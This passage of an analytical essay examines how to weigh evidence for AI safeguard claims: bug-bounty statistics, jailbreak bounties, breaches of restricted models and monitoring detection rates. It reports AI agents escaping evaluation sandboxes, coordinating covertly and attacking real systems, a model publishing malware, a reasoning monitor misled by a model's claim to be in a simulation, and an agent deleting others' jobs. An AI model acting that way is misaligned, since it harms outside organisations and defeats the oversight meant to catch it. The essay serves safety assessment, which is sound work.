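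The four axes were unchanged by September. Anthropic used them in its system card for Fable 5.1 to explain what a critical jailbreak would be, but gave no CJS scores for the candidate breaks it discussed. Anthropic also created the scale, so its own use doesn't show that the industry has adopted it. A good test of the scale would have been for Trajectory Labs and Anthropic to independently score the four sessions that ended in a working exploit and publish both sets of scores.

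## What bug bounties reveal about undiscovered flaws

Trajectory Labs stopped attacking Fable 5.1 after about 74 hours. With a bug bounty, outsiders can keep searching for years, because the company pays for the flaws they report, not their time. A bounty can also produce data that a single red team can't. If many people search the same system separately, the company can estimate how many flaws nobody has found from how often they find the same ones.

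### What a bounty records

The company publishes rules on which systems outsiders may attack, which flaws qualify and how much it pays for each kind. Someone who searches for flaws, called a hunter, sends in a report detailed enough for engineers to reproduce the problem. The engineers decide whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, and whether somebody else reported it earlier. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

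The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) states that most reports to Google lead to no flaw, while one report can lead to several. In 2023 and 2024, 487 people reported 957 distinct vulnerabilities to Google's main programme and its cloud offshoot, excluding special events and grants.

To estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, a company has to keep its duplicate reports. It also needs the date of each report, the payouts and the number of people searching. The last figure is the hardest to get, because a hunter who spends a month on Heron and finds nothing has no reason to report the attempt.

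### Bounties on AI models

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, and hunters found 14 flaws within 24 hours (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*). The bounty covered security flaws in the software around the models but excluded the models' behaviour. OpenAI said this was because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

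Companies have partly avoided this problem by setting a fixed challenge and paying mainly for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early programme that gave hunters access to unreleased safeguards. It later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers it was testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

OpenAI's programmes of this kind concern biology. In July 2025, the task in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) was to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical challenge. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a similar task, with $25,000 for the first single prompt to succeed and $10,000 for the first team to succeed with several prompts. In April 2026, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and limited it to the model in one product, Codex Desktop. In July 2026, OpenAI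 (2026) made this a continuing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

A challenge with more questions is much harder to clear. Suppose a prompt gets a dangerous answer 80% of the time, independently for each question. It would clear a five-question challenge about 33% of the time and a ten-question challenge about 11% of the time. Somebody who wants dangerous answers would hardly mind using five prompts, but the GPT-5.5 terms offered no fixed reward for using several. OpenAI could still pay something for a partial success.

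Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won the $25,000. It may have doubled the reward because nobody had won it, or because somebody had, so an outsider can't use this bounty as evidence either way. There were certainly flaws to find in the summer of 2025, because AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports around the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. But AISI had custom test configurations and roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI's engineers, which ordinary bounty hunters don't get.

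Anthropic reported that hunters in the external bug bounty it ran before launching Fable 5 spent over 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. It didn't disclose the number of hunters or the reward, so outsiders can't tell how many separate, serious attempts were made in those hours.

When Fable 5 returned in July, after the bypass that had led the government to act, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, where security researchers can submit any potential cyber jailbreak of the model. The announcement gives no reward amounts. Accepting narrow jailbreaks gives Anthropic reports to count, whereas a bounty that pays only for universal jailbreaks may produce no reports for a year and then one that reveals a very serious flaw.

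Fable 5 seems to have narrow jailbreaks that can be counted. While the model was offline, 0DIN, which runs a bounty for flaws in AI models, wrote that it already had eleven jailbreaks for the model. That is compatible with Anthropic's result if none of the eleven was universal. 0DIN has a commercial reason to emphasise how many jailbreaks its hunters find, and Anthropic has a reason to reject reports. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, after a researcher's earlier claim, Anthropic concluded that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

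### Two estimates of what remains

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for flaws. Suppose two hunters, Ana and Ben, search Heron's safeguards separately. Ana finds 12 flaws and Ben finds 10, including four that Ana also found.

Ben found four of Ana's 12, or a third. If he was just as likely to find any other flaw, he found about a third of all the flaws there are. His ten are then a third of the total, which is 30. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ flaws on the two lists and *m* on both, the estimate is

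*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Together, Ana and Ben found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. With such small numbers, this is a rough estimate. In the next table, their lists stay at 12 and 10 flaws, and only the overlap changes.

| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 21 | 99 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
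| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

One shared flaw more or fewer moves the estimate of what remains from 12 to 7 or to 21.

With many hunters, the laboratory can use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw. Suppose Heron's bounty has brought in 40 valid reports, including duplicates, and ten flaws were reported only once. The estimated chance is 10/40, or 25%.

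We can see why by comparing each of the 40 reports with the other 39. Ten of them, or a quarter, describe a flaw that no other report does. If the next report comes from the same sort of search, it should also have about a one-in-four chance of describing a new flaw.

This is a different quantity from Ana and Ben's 12 unfound flaws. The 25% could come from 50 undiscovered flaws that would each account for 0.5% of reports, or from 2,500 that would each account for 0.01%. The laboratory can use the 25% to judge whether the bounty is still worth running, but can infer little from it about how many flaws are left.

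### How the estimates go wrong

If Ana and Ben took the same course and read the same blogs, they will notice more of the same flaws, and the overlap might be eight instead of four. The laboratory would then calculate that only one flaw remained undiscovered, although Heron was as weak as before. If they specialise in different kinds of attack, they might share only one flaw, and the estimated total would rise to 120. If Heron has another 80 flaws in a part of the system that neither of them examines, the estimate stays at 30 when the true total is 110.

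Copying has a similar effect on the Good-Turing estimate. If somebody posts a known jailbreak on a forum and 40 people submit it, the laboratory has 80 reports but still has ten flaws that were reported only once. The estimated chance that the next report reveals a new flaw halves to 12.5%, even though those 40 people did not search for flaws.

Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose Heron has ten easy flaws and 100 hard ones. Each hunter has an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 4% chance of finding any given hard one. Ana and Ben would each find about 12 flaws and share six or seven, nearly all easy. The formula would then estimate about 22 flaws in total, with four or five unfound. But about 93 would remain, mostly ones that only a patient criminal would find. The laboratory could estimate the hard flaws separately if it can tell which they are. But about 85%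 of the time Ana and Ben would share no hard flaw, so the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate, which is at least less misleading than an estimate of 22.

Good-Turing estimation works better when some flaws are harder to find than others, but only for predicting the next report from the same bounty participants. It doesn't necessarily predict what a criminal group would find. It also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a universal jailbreak.

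When hunters have found nothing, neither method gives an estimate, because both formulas become 0/0. A laboratory with no reports has to count serious failed attempts instead, as the rule of three requires, but bounty programs seldom record those.

For jailbreaks, the laboratory must also decide what counts as one flaw. Ana and Ben may have used different words to exploit the same weakness in a classifier. If the laboratory counts every wording as a separate flaw, Ana and Ben will share almost none, and the estimated total will be huge. If it groups all role-play attacks together, they will share most of their flaws, and Heron will appear to have few left to find. The laboratory should set the grouping rule before seeing the reports.

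Finally, quick repairs distort the data. Nobody can find a flaw again once the laboratory has repaired it, so almost every flaw is reported only once. Good-Turing then predicts that nearly every future report will be new, even if few flaws are left. The laboratory could get better data by keeping an unrepaired copy of the system for a group of invited hunters.

### How finds fall off

Ordinary software bounties have run long enough to show how the number of finds changes over time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed data from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Finds typically peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. This means that when a programme was ten times as old, it produced about 40% as many finds per week.

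That decline is slow. If the rate falls as 1/*t*^0.4, the running total grows as *t*^0.6 and never levels off. Suppose Heron's bounty followed this curve and brought in 100 flaws in its first six months. Finds would have become much rarer by the end, but the next six months would still bring about 52 more. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence that the flaws are nearly used up. (It is an average, too. Twitter's programme produced finds at an almost constant rate, and the one at VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.)

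Existing programmes also receive fewer reports because hunters leave for new ones. Each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to hunters' expected income. Later flaws in a programme pay more on average, but the chance of finding another falls faster than the pay rises, so an experienced hunter can expect to earn more by switching to a new programme.

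Bug bounty programmes with twice as many hunters found about 2.14 times as many flaws, though part of this may be because programmes with many flaws attract more hunters. Maillart and colleagues also found that each hunter discovers only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, which fits a theory that each person has a particular mix of skills and soon runs out of flaws those skills can find. They recommend recruiting people who have never searched the system over trying to keep those who did well.

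Two other studies by members of the same group support this. *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, used data from HackerOne and Wooyun, the main Chinese platform. It found that reports were declining at many organisations, and that higher pay was associated with more reports. *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* (Peters, 2015) describes earlier work from Penn State, which found that a growing community reports more flaws and a wider variety of them.

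A laboratory can use this to test whether a quiet period means that few flaws remain. If Heron's 50 invited hunters have reported nothing for two months, the laboratory can invite 50 new ones to attack the same version. If the newcomers find flaws within a week, the first group had run out of ideas while Heron still had plenty of flaws. If they also find nothing, there is stronger evidence that few flaws remain.

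### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a reported flaw benefits a company mainly if an attacker would otherwise have found it. Researchers study this through rediscovery, where someone independently finds a flaw that another person already knows about.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about. The data came from a private group that finds and exploits such flaws. The flaws survived 6.9 years on average, but SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5. After a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7%, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. In the same article, Brown of Exodus, a firm that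 sells exploits, puts the average life closer to one year.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than 25,000 reports on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, and about 6,000 on Firefox. About 15% of the Chromium reports and 21% of the Firefox reports were duplicates. In the versions that ordinary people use, separate bug hunters rediscovered 8.6% of the flaws in Chromium and 9.3% of those in Firefox, although developers fixed such flaws within about 80 days on average.

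Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the risk of rediscovery in the RAND data was below 1% over the first 90 days. Hunters therefore rediscovered browser flaws at roughly ten times that rate. One likely reason is that the private group kept hard flaws that suited its purposes, while the browser reports include many that are easy to find. The two studies also count different events. Ablon and Bogart could see only whether a flaw had become public, so their figures would not include a rediscovery that a foreign intelligence service kept secret. Atefi and colleagues add that Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found rediscovery more common than the 1% to 9% in earlier research.

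So no single rediscovery rate carries over to AI safeguards, but the timing of rediscoveries may be more useful. Rediscoveries of browser flaws cluster in the first days after the first report, then continue at a low rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues conclude that the number of easy flaws is limited and that the others may stay hidden for long. A bounty probably removes the easy flaws, which are also the ones an unskilled attacker would use.

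Skilled attackers may look for flaws in different places than outside bounty hunters do. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outside hunters rarely reported on. All 37 exploited Chromium flaws affected the version in general use, compared with 79% of the outside hunters' reports. Atefi and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are small, but the findings are a reason for the Heron laboratory to pay more for the kinds of flaw that criminals would want.

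### Interpreting a quiet bounty

Suppose Heron's bounty runs for six months and nobody reports a universal jailbreak. If one exists, the laboratory will hear about it only if somebody capable searches seriously, finds it, and chooses to report it. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 50% and 70%, the chance of a report is 21%, so there would be no report 79% of the time even if the jailbreak existed. Somebody who initially thought a universal jailbreak was 50% likely should therefore lower that probability only to about 44%.

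**Pay** affects whether capable people search at all. Hunters on HackerOne earned $81 million in a year across more than 1,950 programmes, according to Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million!* (2025). That averages about $42,000 per programme, or roughly 4% of the budget of one criminal group in the Heron claim. The gap is large, although payouts understate the effort because hunters also do a lot of unpaid work.

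Google's experience suggests a way to check whether low pay explains a lack of reports. In July 2024 it raised the rewards for its most serious flaws by up to 200%. Wang and colleagues compared the months before and after, and also looked at Google programmes whose rewards had not changed. Reports of high-value flaws increased. Some came from veterans who turned to more serious targets, and some from skilled newcomers. Google had hardly changed these rewards since 2013, so there had been serious flaws that people could have found but didn't while the rewards were lower. If the Heron laboratory tripled its reward and still received no reports for several months, low pay would become a less likely explanation.

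OpenAI created a similar opportunity in November 2026, when it raised its rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws. The midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). An exceptional finding can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. If OpenAI published the number of critical findings before and after the change, outsiders could learn something about how many it had been missing.

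A bounty's scope affects which findings the company hears about. Under the April terms, a hunter who breaks the GPT-5.5 challenge in the ordinary ChatGPT app but not in Codex Desktop doesn't qualify. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate public bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, which closes some of these gaps.

**Legal fear** matters because a bounty's rules define which tests hunters have permission to run. A test outside those rules may be a crime, so hunters who aren't sure where the boundary lies may stay well inside it. If the bounty covers an AI model, the company may also ban an account that keeps asking about weapons. A bounty would produce better evidence if it gave hunters written legal protection and exempted their accounts from bans, provided that the exemption didn't weaken the safeguards they were testing.

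Bounty hunters may also lack tools that attackers have. Anthropic lists bug-bounty work among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so an honest hunter with an ordinary account can't use the model for much of that work.

Even a busy, well-paid bug bounty leaves some flaws undiscovered. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. The company's security bounty had been running for over three years by then.

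### The price of an attack as evidence

A bounty hunter with a working jailbreak may get a better offer from somebody who wants to use it. Some security economists see an opportunity in this, because the price of a working attack might measure how hard it is to make. Maillart and colleagues credit Schechter with the idea that a market for flaws can reveal how secure an organisation is. Ozment later proposed an auction in which the reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a flaw.

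The Heron laboratory could offer $10,000 for a universal jailbreak and add $10,000 every week. If nobody claimed the reward, it would reach $270,000 after 26 weeks. To reach the criminals' $1 million in that time, it would have to rise by about $38,000 a week.

A jailbreak could cost much less than $270,000 to make even if a $270,000 reward for it goes unclaimed. Suppose an expert's time costs $15,000 a month and the expert expects a 5% chance of success in a month. A reward below $300,000 wouldn't cover the expected cost, so the expert never starts, although someone lucky could find the jailbreak for $15,000. The unclaimed reward is better evidence that nobody already has a jailbreak, since anyone who had one would only need to submit it. But a hunter who thinks nobody else has found the same jailbreak may wait for the reward to rise.

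Market prices have further problems. Ablon and Bogart write that the buyer often sets the price, regardless of how long the flaw took to find. One firm told them its prices were three to five times those publicly listed by Zerodium, a company that buys exploits. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes research with economists at MIT and Harvard, also concludes that price alone doesn't control this market.

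The price of an attack depends on how useful it is as well as how hard it was to find. Within weeks, Anthropic had a classifier ready that blocked Amazon's technique. A buyer who expects a repair that fast won't pay much for a jailbreak, even one that took an expert half a year to find. An exploit for a phone that owners seldom update may sell for far more, even if it took much less work.

A price is most informative when it is low and the attack works. If someone is selling a jailbreak that reliably gets Heron to write exploits for unknown flaws, and the price is $40,000, the laboratory doesn't have to work out how hard the jailbreak was to make. Each of the 20 criminal groups it expects has a budget of $1 million, so any of them could buy it.

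## Breaches, misuse and monitoring after release

Once a restricted model is in use, outsiders test the restriction. They pick their own targets, ignore any agreed scope and don't report their results. When they succeed, the breach is a real attack, so there is no need to establish that the test was realistic.

A reader still has to compare each incident with a particular claim. A break-in can refute the claim that only approved people can use the model without refuting the claim that no criminal group will obtain an exploit. The delay before anyone notices the break-in also matters, because a more dangerous attacker could have used that time.

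### Two weeks inside Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners it had chosen for Project Glasswing, to keep others from using the model's hacking skills. On 21 April 2026, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the first day. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

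SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's story. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model by combining that person's login with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. It had used Mythos regularly since then but avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to escape detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access.

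Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected its core systems, as The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* noted. The statement didn't confirm the launch-day date, the forum, or what the group had done with the model.

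Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August gave the outcome of an investigation almost four months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip reached the company in April. Anthropic then found that several employees of its data-labeling vendors had used a software flaw to get an API key, and had used the key to run models that their work didn't call for. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the weights or reached customer data.

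This is very probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month, model, vendor route and the two weeks all match. But The Next Web doesn't connect the two accounts, and they differ in some details. Bloomberg described forum members who used one contractor's login, while Anthropic described several contractors who exploited a flaw. If these were two incidents, the outcome of the first is still unknown.

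The 90 minutes reflect well on Anthropic's response, but they are not evidence that it could detect the intruders, because the two-week intrusion ended after a tip rather than an alarm.

Suppose that on launch day somebody thought the chance of an unapproved person reaching the model within six months was equally likely to be 5% or 50%. The breach was ten times as likely under the 50% estimate, so that person should now favour that estimate by ten to one. The incident is much weaker evidence against a claim like Heron's, because nobody has reported that the group obtained an exploit. The group's caution suggests that monitoring deters some misuse, but also that a careful thief who starts with harmless requests can go unnoticed.

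David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people probably had access at the partner companies. That is plausible. If 2,000 people have access and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. Lindner also concluded that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That goes too far, because the forum group reportedly had an insider's login, and its success doesn't show how many other people had one.

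### Fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic described campaigns by other AI laboratories to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic bars users in some regions, but the laboratories got around this by using commercial proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released new models, one campaign redirected nearly half of its traffic to them within 24 hours.

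The regional limits and the checks on new accounts both failed to stop organised buyers. Banning one account does little to hinder a buyer who has 20,000. These failures are weaker evidence about the approved tiers, where companies check identity more strictly.

Anthropic noticed the campaigns because copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, which are repetitive and concentrate on a few skills. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, according to a security commentator's reading in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Spread over 20,000 accounts, 10,000 transcripts would average half a transcript per account, so Anthropic could find such an attack only by linking accounts. The commentator also reports that Anthropic caught several attacks that used stolen accounts or keys,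 and that it did so only because it looked across many requests over time.

The criminals in the Heron claim need only one working exploit, which they might get from one account in one long conversation. A company that catches the customers whose misuse is easiest to notice hasn't shown that it would catch these criminals. No one can tell how many smaller copying campaigns Anthropic missed, either.

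### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026 the failure came from inside. OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that it had sealed off. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, and went on to reach the live systems of Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and later sent notices to more than 100 organisations. (A notice doesn't prove that an agent got into the recipient's systems, so this is not a count of breaches.)

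OpenAI's wall had a hole that nobody knew about. In Anthropic's case there was no wall.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Each model was working on a hacking exercise and had been told that it had no internet access. It actually had access because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that owned the test environment, had noticed. Claude Opus 4.7 took one company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

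Anthropic started the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in its response suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic calls the review proactive, and no victim had complained, but the company only looked because a competitor had published a similar failure.

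Anthropic's first search also missed a break-in from January, because it left out the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic disclosed this fourth break-in in September, after it had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

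The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful but small check on it. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The search's designers also already knew what the four incidents looked like.

All four models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard for tests of what a model can do, so containment depended entirely on isolation. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Somebody could have checked this configuration in minutes by trying to load a web page from inside the environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs begin. Prompts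 should instruct the model not to use the internet, whereas the model was previously told only that it had no internet access.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September, it thought the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. A laboratory therefore can't rely on the model to stop when a barrier is missing, and an assessment based only on the July account would have been too reassuring.

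### What silence is worth

Most of the time, monitoring at most companies raises no alarm, and the companies would like to count this as evidence that no breach has occurred. The strength of this evidence depends on the detection rate, which is the probability that monitoring detects a breach that has happened.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has already breached Heron's restriction, and that the monitoring never raises a false alarm. If the detection rate is *d*, there are two ways to hear nothing. Either there was a breach and the monitoring missed it, with probability 0.2 × (1 − *d*), or there was no breach, with probability 0.8. The chance of a breach after silence is the first as a share of both:

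0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8]

| Detection rate | Chance of a breach after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

To bring the 20% down to 5%, the laboratory needs a detection rate of about 79%. Even then, the 5% applies only to the period already monitored. A spring with no detected incidents gives some reassurance about the summer only if the attackers and the model stay much the same.

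The situation in the first row has occurred at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside workers give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges there. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so the eleven months without alerts were not evidence that there was no misuse. Mythos Preview was running on these platforms without biology blocking when the contractors used it.

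Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could use Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message that people had sent. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result could be more informative if Anthropic knows how many of the red-teaming exercises contained harmful material, because it can then calculate what share Sonnet 5 caught.

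Anthropic rightly concluded that other gaps of this kind, unknown to it, had become more likely. A company that finds one such gap should lower its estimate of the detection rate everywhere else. Anthropic also retroactively raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

Partial monitoring is more common than no monitoring. Anthropic samples its staff's use of its models for signs that a model is misbehaving, and ai.rud.is lists the rates. One monitor covers all reasoning traffic from the most common agent tools, and another covers 25% of the potentially consequential actions of common coding agents. The rate is 0.2% for other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, the category in which all the break-ins at real organisations happened.

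The meaning of a 0.2% sampling rate depends on the unit sampled. If the system samples whole sessions, it examines one in 500 bad sessions. If it samples single requests, it has about an even chance of examining at least one request from a session of 350, though that request may look harmless on its own.

Filters that run after the monitor can also discard true alerts. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the true detections. Suppose Heron's monitoring samples half of all breaches, flags 90% of those, and keeps 45% of the flags after filtering. It would then detect about 20% of breaches. If the chance of a breach was initially estimated at 20%, the absence of an alert would lower that estimate only to about 17%.

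Reviewers can also dismiss true alerts. While vetting the environments in which it trains models, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. A laboratory with many false alarms rarely has a period without alerts, so a "silent" period is usually one in which reviewers confirmed none. If Heron's monitors detect 90% of breaches but reviewers dismiss a third of the real alerts, the detection rate falls to 60%, and the chance that a breach has occurred despite a "silent" period is 9%, not 2.4%.

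Delays in finding breaches also lower the effective detection rate. Suppose Heron's monitoring finds every breach, but always takes three months. If breaches are equally likely throughout the six months of the claim, half of them will still be undetected on the last day, so the effective rate on that day is 50%. The laboratory would do better to wait another three months before announcing a clean record.

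Anthropic's September threat report covers cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and it credited their safeguards with greatly reducing the ability to do harm. The safeguards may well have had that effect, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of that period, and readers can't tell which row of the table applies without a detection rate.

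### Measuring the rate with staged breaches

A laboratory can measure how often it detects breaches by staging some of its own. For Heron, a small team would run a series of covert tests at random times, using a login lent by an approved organisation and working on harmless stand-in targets. The laboratory would then record how many of these breaches its staff noticed and how quickly.

A test of monitoring has to define detection beforehand. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that in October, outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems. They reached data from sales, human resources and IT, but no model weights or customer conversations. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. That could count as a detection or a miss, depending on whether the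 first alert came before or after the researchers had read anything important. For Heron, a sensible rule is to count an alert only if somebody acts on it before the team obtains its stand-in exploit.

Small samples are a problem here too. If staff notice nine of ten staged breaches, the measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If the true rate is 55% and staff report nothing, there is still a 10% chance that a breach has occurred, about four times the chance at a 90% detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the laboratory would have to stage 29 breaches and detect every one. That is a lot of work, but far less than running 1,169 clean campaigns at $1 million each.

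When a laboratory tests its monitoring with people posing as thieves, some of them need to avoid asking for exploits. If they all ask immediately, the test will measure only how well the laboratory detects obvious misuse. The group that reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks avoided such requests.

Replaying past incidents is a cheaper way to test monitors. Anthropic ran its monitors on its July cases. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents. The classifiers that supervise its coding agents would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. A second AI model is a poor safeguard if the first model's reasoning can mislead it.

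But three incidents are very few, and Anthropic tested the new monitors on cases it already knew about. A search by Claude had found those cases, so other monitors built on Claude will probably find them too. A breach that Claude tends to overlook would be missing from both the search results and the test.

Someone outside the team should design at least some of the staged breaches. Earlier in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The laboratory also needs to measure how often its monitor works, which is a separate task from finding ways past it.

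### Why published incidents are a biased sample

The public learns of an incident only if somebody detects it and chooses to disclose it. Suppose one laboratory suffers ten breaches in a year, detects eight and publishes all eight, while another suffers 40, detects eight and publishes four. The first has a quarter as many breaches as the second, but a newspaper that counts published incidents would report that it is twice as bad.

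Detecting a breach or misuse depends partly on luck. The public heard about the forum group because somebody talked to Bloomberg. In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was unmonitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs besides its own. ai.rud.is points out that the deletion was how people found out. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. If the agent had quietly copied something instead, nobody might have noticed.

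Companies then choose which of the detected cases to disclose. Anthropic describes the cases in its September threat report as notable rather than typical. According to The Next Web, it also removed one incident entirely from the public version of its August report, although the Claude model that reviewed the draft had rated it among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published under a newer policy of publishing more often, describes milder events, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A rise in published incidents after such a change may not mean that the models have become worse. Legal duties to report would make disclosure less selective, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

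The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days, from OpenAI and Anthropic, do not establish an industry pattern. They don't show how common such incidents are, and they weren't independent, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that led to Anthropic's. But a competitor's lack of similar disclosures is hardly reassuring unless it has searched its own records as Anthropic did.

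Incident reports are more informative when they include the total number of runs examined, because readers can then see how much was checked. In late July, the UK's AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, about one in 12, the models took unauthorised action against real targets. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates aren't comparable, because most of Anthropic's runs may have had no internet connection for the models to misuse.

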